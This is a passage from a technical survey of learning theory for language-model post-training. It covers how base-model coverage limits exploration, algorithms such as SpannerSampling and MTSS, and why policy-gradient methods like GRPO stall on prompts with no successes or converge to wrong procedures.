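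We can't learn much about the exponential factor from the simulations in the greedy-sampling paper. They use six actions, five-dimensional features and β = 1, where the factor is only 2.7. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods, though the curves had a similar shape. But it doesn't need confidence bounds, which can take a lot of compute to calculate for large models.

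The paper leaves open, as a question for further work, whether greedy sampling needs a factor as large as e^(1/β). The example where online DPO fails doesn't settle this, because its exponent is only 1/(8β). The answer matters most when the goal is to maximize the plain reward. As Xie and colleagues point out, a guarantee without the exponential factor can be converted into one for the plain reward by letting β shrink as the number of rounds grows. With the factor e^(1/β), the bound would grow too quickly for this conversion to work.

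## Why the base model's coverage still sets the computing cost

An optimistic learner can get by with few reward queries for any base model, but it still has to find responses worth submitting. To do this, it generates candidates with a model and may discard a great many before submitting one. Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of this work depends on the base model's coverage, even when the reward is exact.

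### Counting reward queries and samples

T_data is the number of reward queries, and T_comp is the number of samples drawn from a model, a proxy for computing time. The distinction matters most when scores take a lot of time or money to get, for example because people supply them or because a proof checker runs slowly.

The analysis covers linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β),

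where φ(x,y) is a vector of d features, θ is a vector of weights, and ∝ means "proportional to". This describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer. If the reward is θ\*·φ(x,y), the optimal penalised policy is π_θ\*.

The learner isn't given the base model's probabilities, and it sees a response's features only after drawing that response from a sampling oracle. The weak oracle returns responses from the base model, which any language model can provide. The strong oracle returns responses from any π_θ the learner specifies. This assumes a lot for text, because the next-token probabilities of π_θ may not have the same simple form as π_θ itself.

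### A response that is expensive to find

The main lower bound, Theorem 2.1, holds even with the strong oracle. It concerns problems with rewards between 0 and 1, |Y| possible responses and base-model coverage of at most C\*. To get within 1/4 of the optimum with probability 3/4, any algorithm must in the worst case either make at least |Y|/8 reward queries or draw on the order of

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C\* }

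samples. With 10^20 responses, β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and C\* = 10,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000. The learner therefore needs either about 10^19 reward queries or on the order of 10,000 samples.

The proof uses a single prompt and an exact reward. The base model nearly always gives the same useless response, which has reward 0. With probability p = 1/10,000 it gives a hidden response y\*, which has reward 1. It never gives any other response, and those all have reward 0. The features of y\* are θ\*, a unit vector in a random direction, and every other response has features of zero. Until the base model draws y\*, the learner sees only the useless response and a reward of 0, so it has nothing to guide its search.

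One way to find y\* is to sample from the base model, which takes about 10,000 draws on average. The other is to search the parameter space for a policy π_θ that favours y\*. Moving from the base model to π_θ multiplies the odds of y\* by e^(θ·θ\*/β), so the odds become even only when θ·θ\* reaches 0.46. If the learner picks θ without information about θ\*, then θ·θ\* is typically about 0.01 in 8,000 dimensions, and the chance that it reaches 0.46 is below 10^−300. The term e^(β²d/2) in the bound represents the computation this search requires.

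The term e^(1/(2β)) comes from the KL penalty. The best penalised value in this problem is about 1 − β·log(1/p), which falls to 1/2 when p = e^(−1/(2β)). If p were much smaller, the penalty would cancel most of the reward for producing y\*, and a learner that never found y\* would lose little.

The next table compares three strategies for this problem.

| Strategy | Reward queries | Samples |
|---|---|---|
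| Submit all possible responses in a random order | 5 × 10^19 on average | None |
| Draw from the base model and score every draw | About 10,000 on average | About 10,000 on average |
| Draw from the base model and score only draws with new features | 2 | About 10,000 on average |

The last strategy works because the learner has access to a response's features before querying its reward. It makes almost no reward queries, but it still has to draw the samples.

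The bound for the strong oracle depends on what the oracle reveals, which is the features of each draw but not the draw's probability. If it also returned exact probabilities, the hidden-response problem would be easy. The probability of the useless response under π_θ depends on θ only through θ·θ\*, so the learner could solve for θ\* with d + 1 queries, and a draw from π_θ\* would almost certainly be y\*. Foster and colleagues expect lower bounds to be harder to prove when the learner sees probabilities, and they leave that case open. Probabilities would not help with the weak oracle in this problem, because they would reveal only how rare the hidden response is.

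### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, applies the third strategy to the general linear case. It needs only the weak oracle and works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It looks for a pair whose feature difference, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), points in a direction that the pairs kept so far barely cover. When it finds one, it queries both rewards and keeps the pair. The kept pairs are the "spanner".
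2. It fits the weights θ to the reward differences in all scored pairs by least squares.
3. It truncates the fitted reward. The predicted advantage of y over y′ is θ·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)) where the spanner covers that direction well, and zero elsewhere.
4. It draws y′ from the base model and y from the optimal penalised policy for the truncated reward. It scores both, adds them to its data and returns to step 2.

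The potential argument used earlier for optimism also bounds the size of the spanner in terms of d and the uncertainty threshold, no matter how many pairs the learner draws. Drawing more pairs therefore takes more computing but doesn't push the number of reward queries past that bound.

The base model's coverage determines how many draws the learner needs. If the optimal policy produces a type of response with probability q, the base model produces it with probability at least q/C_cov(π\*_β). A learner that draws many more than C_cov(π\*_β) pairs for each prompt will therefore probably sample the directions that matter for the optimal policy. It may miss other directions, but these have little effect on the result.

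To produce y in step 4, the algorithm uses rejection sampling. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its predicted reward. In the example where the correct response has base probability 1/10,000, with β = 0.1 and the true reward in place of a fitted one, the sampler always accepts the correct response and accepts a wrong one with probability e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. About 69% of accepted responses are correct, the same share as under the optimal policy. Each accepted response takes about 6,900 draws on average, which equals the base-model coverage in this example.

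Truncation limits the computation this step needs while the weights are still inaccurate. Without it, the fitted reward could be far too high in a direction with little data, and the policy could favour responses that the base model almost never gives. The algorithm sets its threshold so that the predicted advantage is off by at most β in well-covered directions. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns this error into a factor of at most e. For most prompts, the truncated policy's largest probability ratio to the base model is then at most 2e² (about 15) times C_cov(π\*_β).

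Leaving out logarithmic factors, the guarantee is

T_data ≈ (R_max²/β)·d²/min{ε, β} and

T_comp ≈ C_cov(π\*_β)·(R_max²/β²)·T_data².

With R_max = 1, d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 10,000 reward queries and, at a coverage of 6,900, about 7 × 10^13 samples. If the base model gave the correct response with probability 1/100 instead of 1/10,000, coverage would fall to about 100 and the number of samples to 10^12, while the number of reward queries would stay the same. The sample counts are far larger than coverage alone would require because they grow with the square of T_data. The algorithm matches the lower bound only in its dependence on coverage, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the other factors.

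SpannerSampling also has a better reward-query bound than XPO at high accuracy. Once ε is below β, its number of queries grows as 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for XPO. The method works with preference labels instead of scores, but the number of queries is then multiplied by a factor exponential in R_max.

The learned policy filters base-model responses, so even after training, each new answer takes a number of draws proportional to C_cov(π\*_β). The method also relies on fixed features. Foster and colleagues expect it to extend to policy classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but it is unclear how to define a spanner for a transformer whose features change during training.

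Some practical evidence suggests that choosing responses by their uncertainty can save labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma models with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and used those estimates to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 preference labels, they matched offline training on 200,000. Their method also updates both models continuously and changes the reinforcement signal, so exploration may account for only part of the gain. The label savings don't establish how much sampling it would take to get a rare response.

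### Why changing the training objective is not enough

XPO changes the training loss, then submits responses from the resulting policy. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it submits is sampled directly from some policy in its class. Online DPO and XPO are both proper, as is any method that chooses its exploring policy by minimising a loss over the class and submits that policy's responses. SpannerSampling is improper because it draws many responses and chooses which ones to submit.

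They prove that no proper algorithm can be efficient in both reward queries and computing time for all linear softmax problems, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with e^(1/β). The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

The construction encodes such a logic problem in the features. Each response represents a clause, which is a small set of conditions on true-or-false variables. The hidden weights θ\* represent an assignment of values that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Every policy π_θ gives nearly all its probability to a useless response unless θ represents an assignment that satisfies many clauses. A proper learner limited to a small number of reward queries would therefore use almost all of them on the useless response unless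 it found such an assignment, which the conjecture implies is too hard.

SpannerSampling avoids the logic problem because it can draw from the base model until an informative response appears, then request a score. The result answers the open question about XPO. Its guarantee on reward queries holds, but if the conjecture is true, no implementation of XPO can be efficient for every linear softmax class. This is a worst-case result that uses contrived features, so exploration bonuses may still help on ordinary tasks.

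### Restarting from a partial response

The coverage of whole responses can be very poor even when the base model is nearly right at every token. Suppose the optimal policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 20 steps. The ratio for the whole response is then 2^20, or about a million, although the largest ratio for a single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as

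C_cond(π\*_β) = the largest value of π\*_β(next token)/π_ref(next token) over all prompts, positions and partial responses.

The multi-turn algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of samples polynomial in C_cond instead of C_cov. It starts with the last token and works backwards, collecting partial responses whose features are informative. At each position, it estimates the value of a token choice, given the policy it has already learned for the later positions.

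MTSS has to restart generation from partial responses of its choice. It also needs the optimal policy to have a linear softmax form at every token. Linear rewards do not guarantee this, because the value of an early token depends on an average over everything that might follow, and that average need not be linear in the token's features. The 20-digit lock from the previous section shows how strong the assumption is. Any algorithm needs on the order of 10^20 reward queries to open the lock, but when the assumption holds, MTSS needs only a number polynomial in d, the response length and the size of the weights. No small set of features with moderate weights can therefore meet the assumption for all possible codes. Foster and colleagues present MTSS as a proof of concept with large polynomial factors. Its "tokens" can also be longer units, such as the lemmas in a proof, because its bounds do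 not depend on the number of possible actions.

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes between the saving due to restarts and the effect of how much information the model returns. In its example, the base model's predictions encode a hidden path of H tokens. While the tokens so far follow the path, the model gives the right next token a higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, all its predictions are uniform and contain no information about the path.

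A learner that must start each response from the beginning can reach the last step only if the model happens to sample every earlier token correctly. If the right token has probability p₊ at each step, reliably finding the last token takes at least about 1/(3·p₊^(H−1)) responses in the worst case. Seeing log-probabilities, or even the full next-token distribution at every position of the sampled response, does not change this bound. A learner that can return to a partial response and extend it can settle each token by majority vote before moving on to the next.

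With ten possible tokens, p₊ = 1/2 and H = 50, restarting takes at most 4,650 next-token samples to recover the path with 95% probability, while sampling complete responses would take at least 1.9 × 10^14. Rege also reports an exponential gap for the KL-penalised objective with outcome rewards.

Restarts help in this example because the model already favours the right token at every step. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives worst-case lower bounds on sampling time for samplers that can draw next tokens after any partial response and query a reward model on it. These bounds grow exponentially with response length, with or without an approximate reward model, so a learner that can restart still needs useful information at the intermediate steps.

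### Where base-model coverage comes from

If base-model coverage sets the computing cost, it matters why pre-training would produce a model with good coverage. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token in its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Coverage Principle* that this can produce good coverage even when the cross-entropy value would predict poor coverage.

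They replace the largest probability ratio with a coverage profile. For a comparison policy π and a trained model π̂, this is

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability, under π, that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Suppose each prompt has one correct response and π always gives it. If a model gives the correct response with probability 1/10 on 90% of prompts, 1/1,000 on 9% and 1/1,000,000 on 1%, its largest ratio is a million. But Cov_100 is 10% and Cov_10,000 is 1%, so about 10,000 draws per prompt are enough for nearly all prompts. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines how well this method can do. In the worst case, its shortfall is roughly proportional to Cov_N.

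Cross-entropy gives a much more pessimistic forecast. It differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant, and this divergence leads to the bound

Cov_N(π‖π̂) ≤ KL(π‖π̂)/log(N/e).

Under the bound, N must be about e^(KL/ε) to bring the share of uncovered responses down to ε. For a divergence of 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 485 million draws, and doubling the divergence raises the number to about 2 × 10^17. The divergence for whole responses usually grows with their length, so the bound soon becomes useless for long ones.

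A few rare responses can dominate the divergence. For example, suppose a certain response has a probability of 1/1,000 in the data distribution and the model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in them. The best fit to the examples then gives it probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the distribution.

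The paper's main theorem shows that this holds quite generally for a model that maximises the likelihood of n training examples. If such a model gives an example N times less probability than the true data distribution does, it loses log N in log-likelihood on that example. A model that did this on many examples would need large gains elsewhere to compensate. Those gains are limited, because no model can beat the true distribution on average, and a model from a class of limited richness can't beat it by much through luck. The model with the highest likelihood therefore can't leave many examples uncovered.

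For a linear model with d features, the uncovered share is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, and the response length H appears only inside a logarithm. By contrast, Chen and colleagues construct single-feature problems in which the learned model's divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4.

The same pattern appeared in models trained on a graph reasoning task. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the response, while the coverage profile did not change with length. During training, the divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence could therefore give a worse starting point for best-of-N sampling. The paper proposes instead a tournament that rejects a checkpoint if another candidate gives many of the examples at least N times as much probability. This method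 selected better checkpoints in the paper's test.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. But Chen and colleagues find that the uncovered share can grow with response length under a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which is closer to how developers pre-train language models. Limiting the size of each update by normalising the gradient removes this dependence on length in their linear setting.

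Good coverage of the training text helps with a task only if the text contains good responses to that task. If 10% of the text's responses are correct, the shortfall on the task can be ten times the share of the text's responses that the model fails to cover, even with ten times as many draws. Online learning therefore still depends on a fixed dataset, the pre-training text. That dependence affects how many samples the learner must draw, whereas the offline condition determined whether the data could identify a good policy at all. Coverage may be better than the profile suggests, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer and the profile treats each whole response separately.

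It is less clear whether reinforcement learning needs the same coverage as best-of-N sampling, and Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions are unknown. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that with outcome rewards, any algorithm may need exponentially many reward queries in the worst case to improve much on a base model trained by stochastic gradient descent.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how the starting probability affects learning by fine-tuning models to change how often they produced a target string, then rewarding only that string. Models that almost never produced it failed to learn. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B, which began at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned, while Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5%, never learned. The two models also differ in size and generation,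 so the comparison doesn't establish a threshold. A probability of 0.5% still means one success in 200 draws on average, so a learner that drew a few thousand responses and trained on the successes would have had examples to learn from. The smaller model therefore probably failed more because of how the training used its samples than because of any limit that coverage imposes.

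## What analyses of policy-gradient training show

SpannerSampling and MTSS are mainly tools for proving theorems. Language model developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which sample responses from the current policy, score them, and change the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. These methods explore passively, so the previous section's lower bound on sampling applies to them. Analyses also show that poor coverage can increase the number of reward queries they need, and that training can settle on a wrong procedure even when the base model often produces the right one.

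### Prompts on which every sample fails

The most basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. The learner draws a response y to a prompt x, receives a reward r, and changes its parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η·r·∇log π_θ(y|x),

where η is the step size and ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the direction that increases the log-probability of y fastest. If rewards are 0 or 1, a correct response becomes more likely and a wrong one changes nothing. On average the update follows the gradient of the expected reward. But if every response to a prompt fails, the update from that prompt is exactly zero, whatever the model's architecture.

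Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, draws several responses to each prompt and replaces r with the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. The advantages are all zero if the whole group fails, and also if the whole group succeeds. When each response succeeds with probability p, a group of g responses therefore gives no gradient with probability

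p^g + (1 − p)^g,

a quantity that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses. With groups of eight, more than half give no gradient once p falls below about 8.3%. In the example with 1,000 responses, where p is 1/10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains the correct response. Larger groups contain it more often but don't reduce the total number of draws needed.

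In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters answered only 0.08% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail with probability 0.994. A prompt with three solved examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups provide a gradient. The prompt improved the model's coverage without any training. These calculations assume that all questions are equally hard. If difficulty varies, fewer groups contain a success at the same average rate.

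Groups without a gradient are also common in models that perform better. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, in which 58.8% of 16,882 training steps had identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. It can rise even when the model is improving, because more groups then have only correct responses. For small models, though, *COPO* (2025) finds that most prompts get no correct response. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, which avoids empty updates but teaches the model nothing about the prompts it fails.

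Training only on prompts that a model always or never solves is no better. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) selected 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. During training, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

Giving hard prompts more weight can help only after the model has produced a correct response to them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes such a method, MaxRL, and notes that it also gets no gradient from a prompt with no correct sample. In the paper's tests, models trained with MaxRL still produced at least one correct response on a larger share of the training prompts than models trained with GRPO.

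### The mismatch ratio

The problem is much older than language models. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a learner that walks along a row of 50 states and receives a reward only at the right-hand end. Two of its three actions move it left and one moves it right. A policy that picks actions at random takes about 10^15 steps on average to reach the reward, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. That estimate is close to the gradient's true size but gives no information about its direction.

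Training can also make coverage worse. In a second example, the learner initially spends 20% of its time in a state where it has something important to learn. Following the gradient first improves its behaviour elsewhere, which reduces its visits to that state to about one step in ten million. Progress then almost stops, even though the gradient is exact.

Kakade and Langford propose letting the learner start from a wider range of states, which they call a restart distribution, μ. Their guarantee compares the states that the learner visits with those that the best policy visits. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s when it starts from μ, and d\*(s) the share for the best policy when it starts from the usual starting states. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. Suppose no policy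 has an average advantage above ε on the states that π visits. Then π falls short of the best policy by at most

ε·H·max over s of d\*(s)/d_π(s),

where H is roughly the number of steps ahead that the objective takes into account. The last factor is the mismatch ratio. It appears because the shortfall depends on the advantages at the states the best policy visits, while the gradient weights them by how often π visits each state. If π hardly ever visits a state, a large advantage there barely affects the gradient.

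The mismatch ratio is therefore a coverage coefficient in a guarantee for online learning, but it measures coverage by the learner's own visits instead of by logged data. In Kakade and Langford's algorithm, the restart distribution affects how good the final policy is guaranteed to be, but not the bound on how many updates the learner makes before stopping.

For text, where a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the mismatch ratio can grow exponentially with length, as base-model coverage does. In the earlier example, the best policy doubles the base model's probability of the right token at each of 20 steps, so the ratio just before the last token is 2^19 at the start of training. Starting some attempts from correct partial responses would reduce this ratio, as the restarts in MTSS do.

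Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive a convergence rate from this relationship. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state and action, gradient ascent on the action probabilities gets within ε of the best policy after a number of steps of order

|S|·|A|·H⁶·D²/ε²,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest value of d\*(s)/μ(s). As *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains, such a ratio is finite only if μ includes every state that the best policy visits, and a uniform μ keeps it at or below |S|. Ordinary language-model training starts every response at the prompt. D is then infinite for any response longer than one token, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

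Agarwal and colleagues also show that the condition is needed for methods that stop when the gradient is small. They consider a chain where one of four actions leads toward the reward, and policies that pick this action less than a quarter of the time in every state. With 602 states, the gradient is smaller than 10^−71, but the policy's value is at least 75 below the best. They point out that this lower bound doesn't apply to all learners. Algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length, so the exponential difficulty comes from relying on the gradient.

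The natural policy gradient is the one exception. It adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state and action, it gets within ε after at most 2H²/ε steps, a bound with no mismatch ratio. In the example with 1,000 responses, if each response has its own score (logit) and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the ordinary gradient for the correct response is p(1 − p), or about 1/10,000 at the start. With a step size of 1, the policy needs about 10,000 steps to give the correct response probability 1/2. The natural gradient multiplies the odds of the correct response by e at every step, so it needs only 10. But an exact gradient already includes the correct response's advantage, which the learner can't determine until it has tried that response, so natural gradients don't shorten the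 search for it.

### Reward queries when the base model sometimes succeeds

The classical bounds cover almost any decision problem, so they are loose for language models. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a narrower model and get nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of N tokens, each chosen from k options. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The policy scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features, w·φ, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax.

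The main assumption is a margin γ. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and some weight vector w\* of length 1 must score the correct next token at least γ above every other token, at every position where the text so far is correct. This is a strong form of realizability because one set of weights has to answer every prompt correctly by this margin.

In this setting, a REINFORCE update on a successful attempt is the same as a supervised training step on the correct response, and a failed attempt changes nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works like supervised learning in which only a fraction α of attempts produce an example, where α is the probability that the sampling policy gives the correct response. Supervised training needs about 1/(γ²ε) examples to reach error ε, up to logarithmic factors. With one attempt per prompt, the policy gradient needs about 1/(αγ²ε) reward queries.

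The learner can do better by spending extra attempts only where it fails. It first submits a response from its current policy. If that response is wrong, it draws more, half of them from the base model and half uniformly at random, until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. The total is then about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries. The two terms add because a learner with margin γ needs only about 1/γ² corrections in total, however many prompts it sees. Each correction takes about 1/α extra queries, and the other prompts take one query each. With γ = 0.1, α = 1/10,000 and ε = 1%, the total is about a million queries, compared with 100 million for one attempt per prompt.

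### The likelihood quantile and the base-model barrier

The likelihood α differs between prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarise these differences with the likelihood quantile Q(ε), chosen so that the base model's likelihood is at least Q(ε) on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A learner that only needs an average error of about ε can ignore the hardest prompts, so Q(ε) replaces α in the bound.

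The coverage example from the previous section had likelihoods of 1/10 on 90% of prompts, 1/1,000 on 9% and 1/1,000,000 on 1%, so its likelihood quantile changes sharply with the target.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Extra queries per correction, about |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/10 | 10 |
| 5% | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The likelihood quantile is the inverse of the coverage profile from *The Coverage Principle*. Given an acceptable share of uncovered prompts, it gives the number of draws that the other prompts need. Uniform guessing limits the number of draws to about k^N per correction, even when the base model is very poor.

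Two lower bounds show that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. Under the first, any learner with access to the base model and outcome rewards needs about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) reward queries, up to logarithmic factors, and at least on the order of 1/(γ²ε) prompts. This bound holds however the learner chooses its queries, even if it explores deliberately.

The second result concerns pre-training on n prompts with their correct responses. If n is below the order of 1/(γ²ε), every pre-training algorithm that produces a model of this kind has some problem on which Q(ε) is no better than k^−N, the likelihood under uniform guessing. With more examples than that, supervised training reaches an error of about ε without reinforcement learning.

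The paper calls these results together the base model barrier. Reinforcement learning can make the model reliable with few queries on prompts that it sometimes answers correctly. But reducing the overall error well below that of supervised training on the same n examples can take on the order of k^N/γ² queries, which is more than 10^20 for k = 10 and N = 20. Supervised training would need about ten times as many labelled examples to reduce its error tenfold, because each example contains the answer.

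This doesn't contradict SpannerSampling's bound on reward queries. That bound assumes linear rewards, so the scores of wrong responses help predict the score of the right one. In the model here, every wrong response scores 0, and the features only help the learner apply what it learns from one correct response to other prompts.

### Rewards for each token

The barrier disappears if the verifier also checks partial responses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a process reward that equals 1 as long as the tokens so far match the beginning of the correct response. When its own response fails, the learner can try tokens at the first position until the verifier accepts one, then do the same at each later position. With uniform guessing, a correction takes about Nk queries instead of k^N. For k = 10 and N = 20, that is 200 queries instead of 10^20.

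The base model now matters only through the probability it gives the least likely correct token in a response. The token-level likelihood quantile is the level that this probability meets or exceeds on all but a share ε of prompts. It is at least as high as the quantile for whole responses, and for a base model that guesses uniformly among k tokens it is 1/k at any response length. If the base model gives every correct token a probability of at least 1/2, the 200 queries fall to about 40, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

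The process reward in this theorem is exact at every position. It accepts a partial response only if that response leads to the answer, so it provides more information than a check that each proof step is valid. The paper leaves open how to learn such a reward efficiently.

An experiment on synthetic data compares outcome rewards with process rewards. The prompts were clustered around 32 centres, and each response had 128 tokens with 32 options per token. After supervised training, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12 at four of the centres. During 4,000 steps of policy-gradient training with outcome rewards, none of the four improved and the test error levelled off. With process rewards, the average likelihood at these centres rose and the test error kept falling.

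Simple arithmetic mostly explains the result with outcome rewards. Each step used 1,024 prompts, so the four centres received about 500,000 attempts in total. At the starting likelihoods, the chance that even one would succeed was less than one in a million. The model could have improved at these centres only by applying what it learned at the other 28, and little would transfer because the centres are at right angles to one another.

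Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also measured the likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. They drew 64 responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and used the share that were correct as the likelihood. The post-trained model had the higher quantile for large ε, but for small ε both models' quantiles were zero. This fits the theory, in which post-training helps where the base model already sometimes succeeds.

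However, 64 samples are too few to show that a problem is out of reach. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 64 attempts in 53% of cases, and 1% is a high enough success rate for reinforcement learning to use. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which could hide rare solutions. The comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training.

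### When success doesn't identify the right steps

A prompt with some successes gives a gradient, but the gradient can be uninformative or favour the wrong steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that solves a problem in S steps. At each step it picks one of several fixed skills, such as multiplying two earlier values or copying the last one. The skill determines the next token, and the verifier checks only the final output. The learner updates only on successful responses.

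Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio for a skill at a given step:

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill) / P(success if it doesn't).

They prove that training, on average, makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the model picks the skill in half of its responses, and 30% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. The skill then appears in 60% of the successes, so training on them pulls its probability from 50% toward 60%. The expected update is proportional to the difference between these two percentages, whether or not the skill is part of the correct procedure.

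*LongRLVR* (2026) derives a similar expression for a model that must select the relevant passages of a long document. The gradient for selecting a passage is p(1 − p) times the difference it makes to the expected reward, where p is the probability of selecting it. If the task requires 20 passages and the model selects each one half the time, a single passage affects the reward only when the other 19 are also selected, so its gradient is about 5 × 10^−7.

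Barzilai and colleagues also give a condition under which training finds the correct procedure. The correct skill at each step must have a ratio of at least 1 + a for some a > 0, and every other skill must have a ratio below 1. This has to hold for all policies that pick the correct skills at least as often as the base model does. If p₀ is the base model's lowest probability for a correct skill and m is the smaller of p₀ and ε, the success rate reaches 1 − ε after a number of updates of order

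(1 + 1/a)·S²·log(S/m)/m².

Doubling the number of steps thus roughly quadruples the number of updates, provided a stays the same. Whether it does depends on the problem.

Parity is an exception. The answer is the product of an unknown subset of d inputs, each 1 or −1, and at each step the model decides whether to include the next input. Any wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one input helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct. For a base model that decides at random, a is therefore only 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million at d = 20. Half of all responses earn a reward, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight lack a gradient, but training still takes exponentially long because the successes contain almost no information about which decisions were right.

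The condition is much easier to meet if each mistake lowers the chance of success without ruling it out. If every wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ, then a is at least (1 − λ)/λ, regardless of the number of steps. At λ = 1/2, a correct step doubles the chance of success. Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are closer to this case than to parity, because language models often recover from mistakes.

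But the bound counts only updates on successful responses, not the failed responses between them. At λ = 1/2, a base model that picks the right skill half the time succeeds on an S-step response with probability 0.75^S, which is about one in 315 for 20 steps and one in 3 × 10^12 for 100 steps. The number of updates grows with the square of the length, while the number of samples needed to begin training grows exponentially. If the base model picks the right skill 90% of the time, 0.6% of 100-step responses succeed, so training is feasible.

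### A wrong procedure that often earns reward

Barzilai and colleagues' last example shows that the base model can also determine which procedure training finds. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts 1, 1 after either prompt but accepts 2, 2 only after prompt 1, so always writing 1, 1 earns the reward every time, while always writing 2, 2 earns it half the time.

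Let p₀ be the base model's probability of writing 1 at each step. If the first digit is 1, the response succeeds when the second digit is also 1, with probability p₀. If the first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is 2 and the prompt is 1, with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore

ρ = 2p₀/(1 − p₀),

which is above 1 only when p₀ is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training converges to a reward of 100% if p₀ is above 1/3 and 50% if it is below.

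At p₀ = 0.3, the average reward rises from 33.5% to 50% while the model unlearns the correct procedure. By the end, the model always succeeds on prompt 1 and always fails on prompt 2, so no group contains both outcomes and GRPO would have no gradient left.

Poor coverage can't explain this failure, because the base model writes 1, 1 in 9% of its responses and the verifier always scores it correctly. A learner that kept a separate record for each pair of digits would soon find that 1, 1 always succeeds. Policy-gradient training fails to learn this because it credits each digit with its average success over everything else the model currently does.

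The result also depends on how training weights the prompts. Prompt 1 supplies most of the successes at p₀ = 0.3, and most of its successes are 2, 2. If the successes on each prompt had the same total weight, prompt 2 would push the policy towards 1, 1 more strongly than prompt 1 pushes it towards 2, 2. By the same kind of calculation, training would then reach the correct procedure from any p₀ above zero. This is a reason to give hard prompts more weight, as MaxRL does, although extra weight doesn't help with prompts that have no successes.

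### How much carries over to real networks

The zero update after a complete failure follows from the REINFORCE formula, so it holds for a transformer of any size, not only for these simplified models. A real network may still improve on a failed prompt because of updates from other prompts. The two recent analyses limit this transfer by keeping the features fixed.

Barzilai and colleagues justify assuming fixed features by citing work which shows that a large pre-trained network, fine-tuned with a small learning rate, behaves approximately like a linear model whose features stay fixed after pre-training. The approximation is most plausible for short runs that change the network only slightly. Long reinforcement learning runs may change the features, and a prompt that was unrelated to the others could then become related to them.

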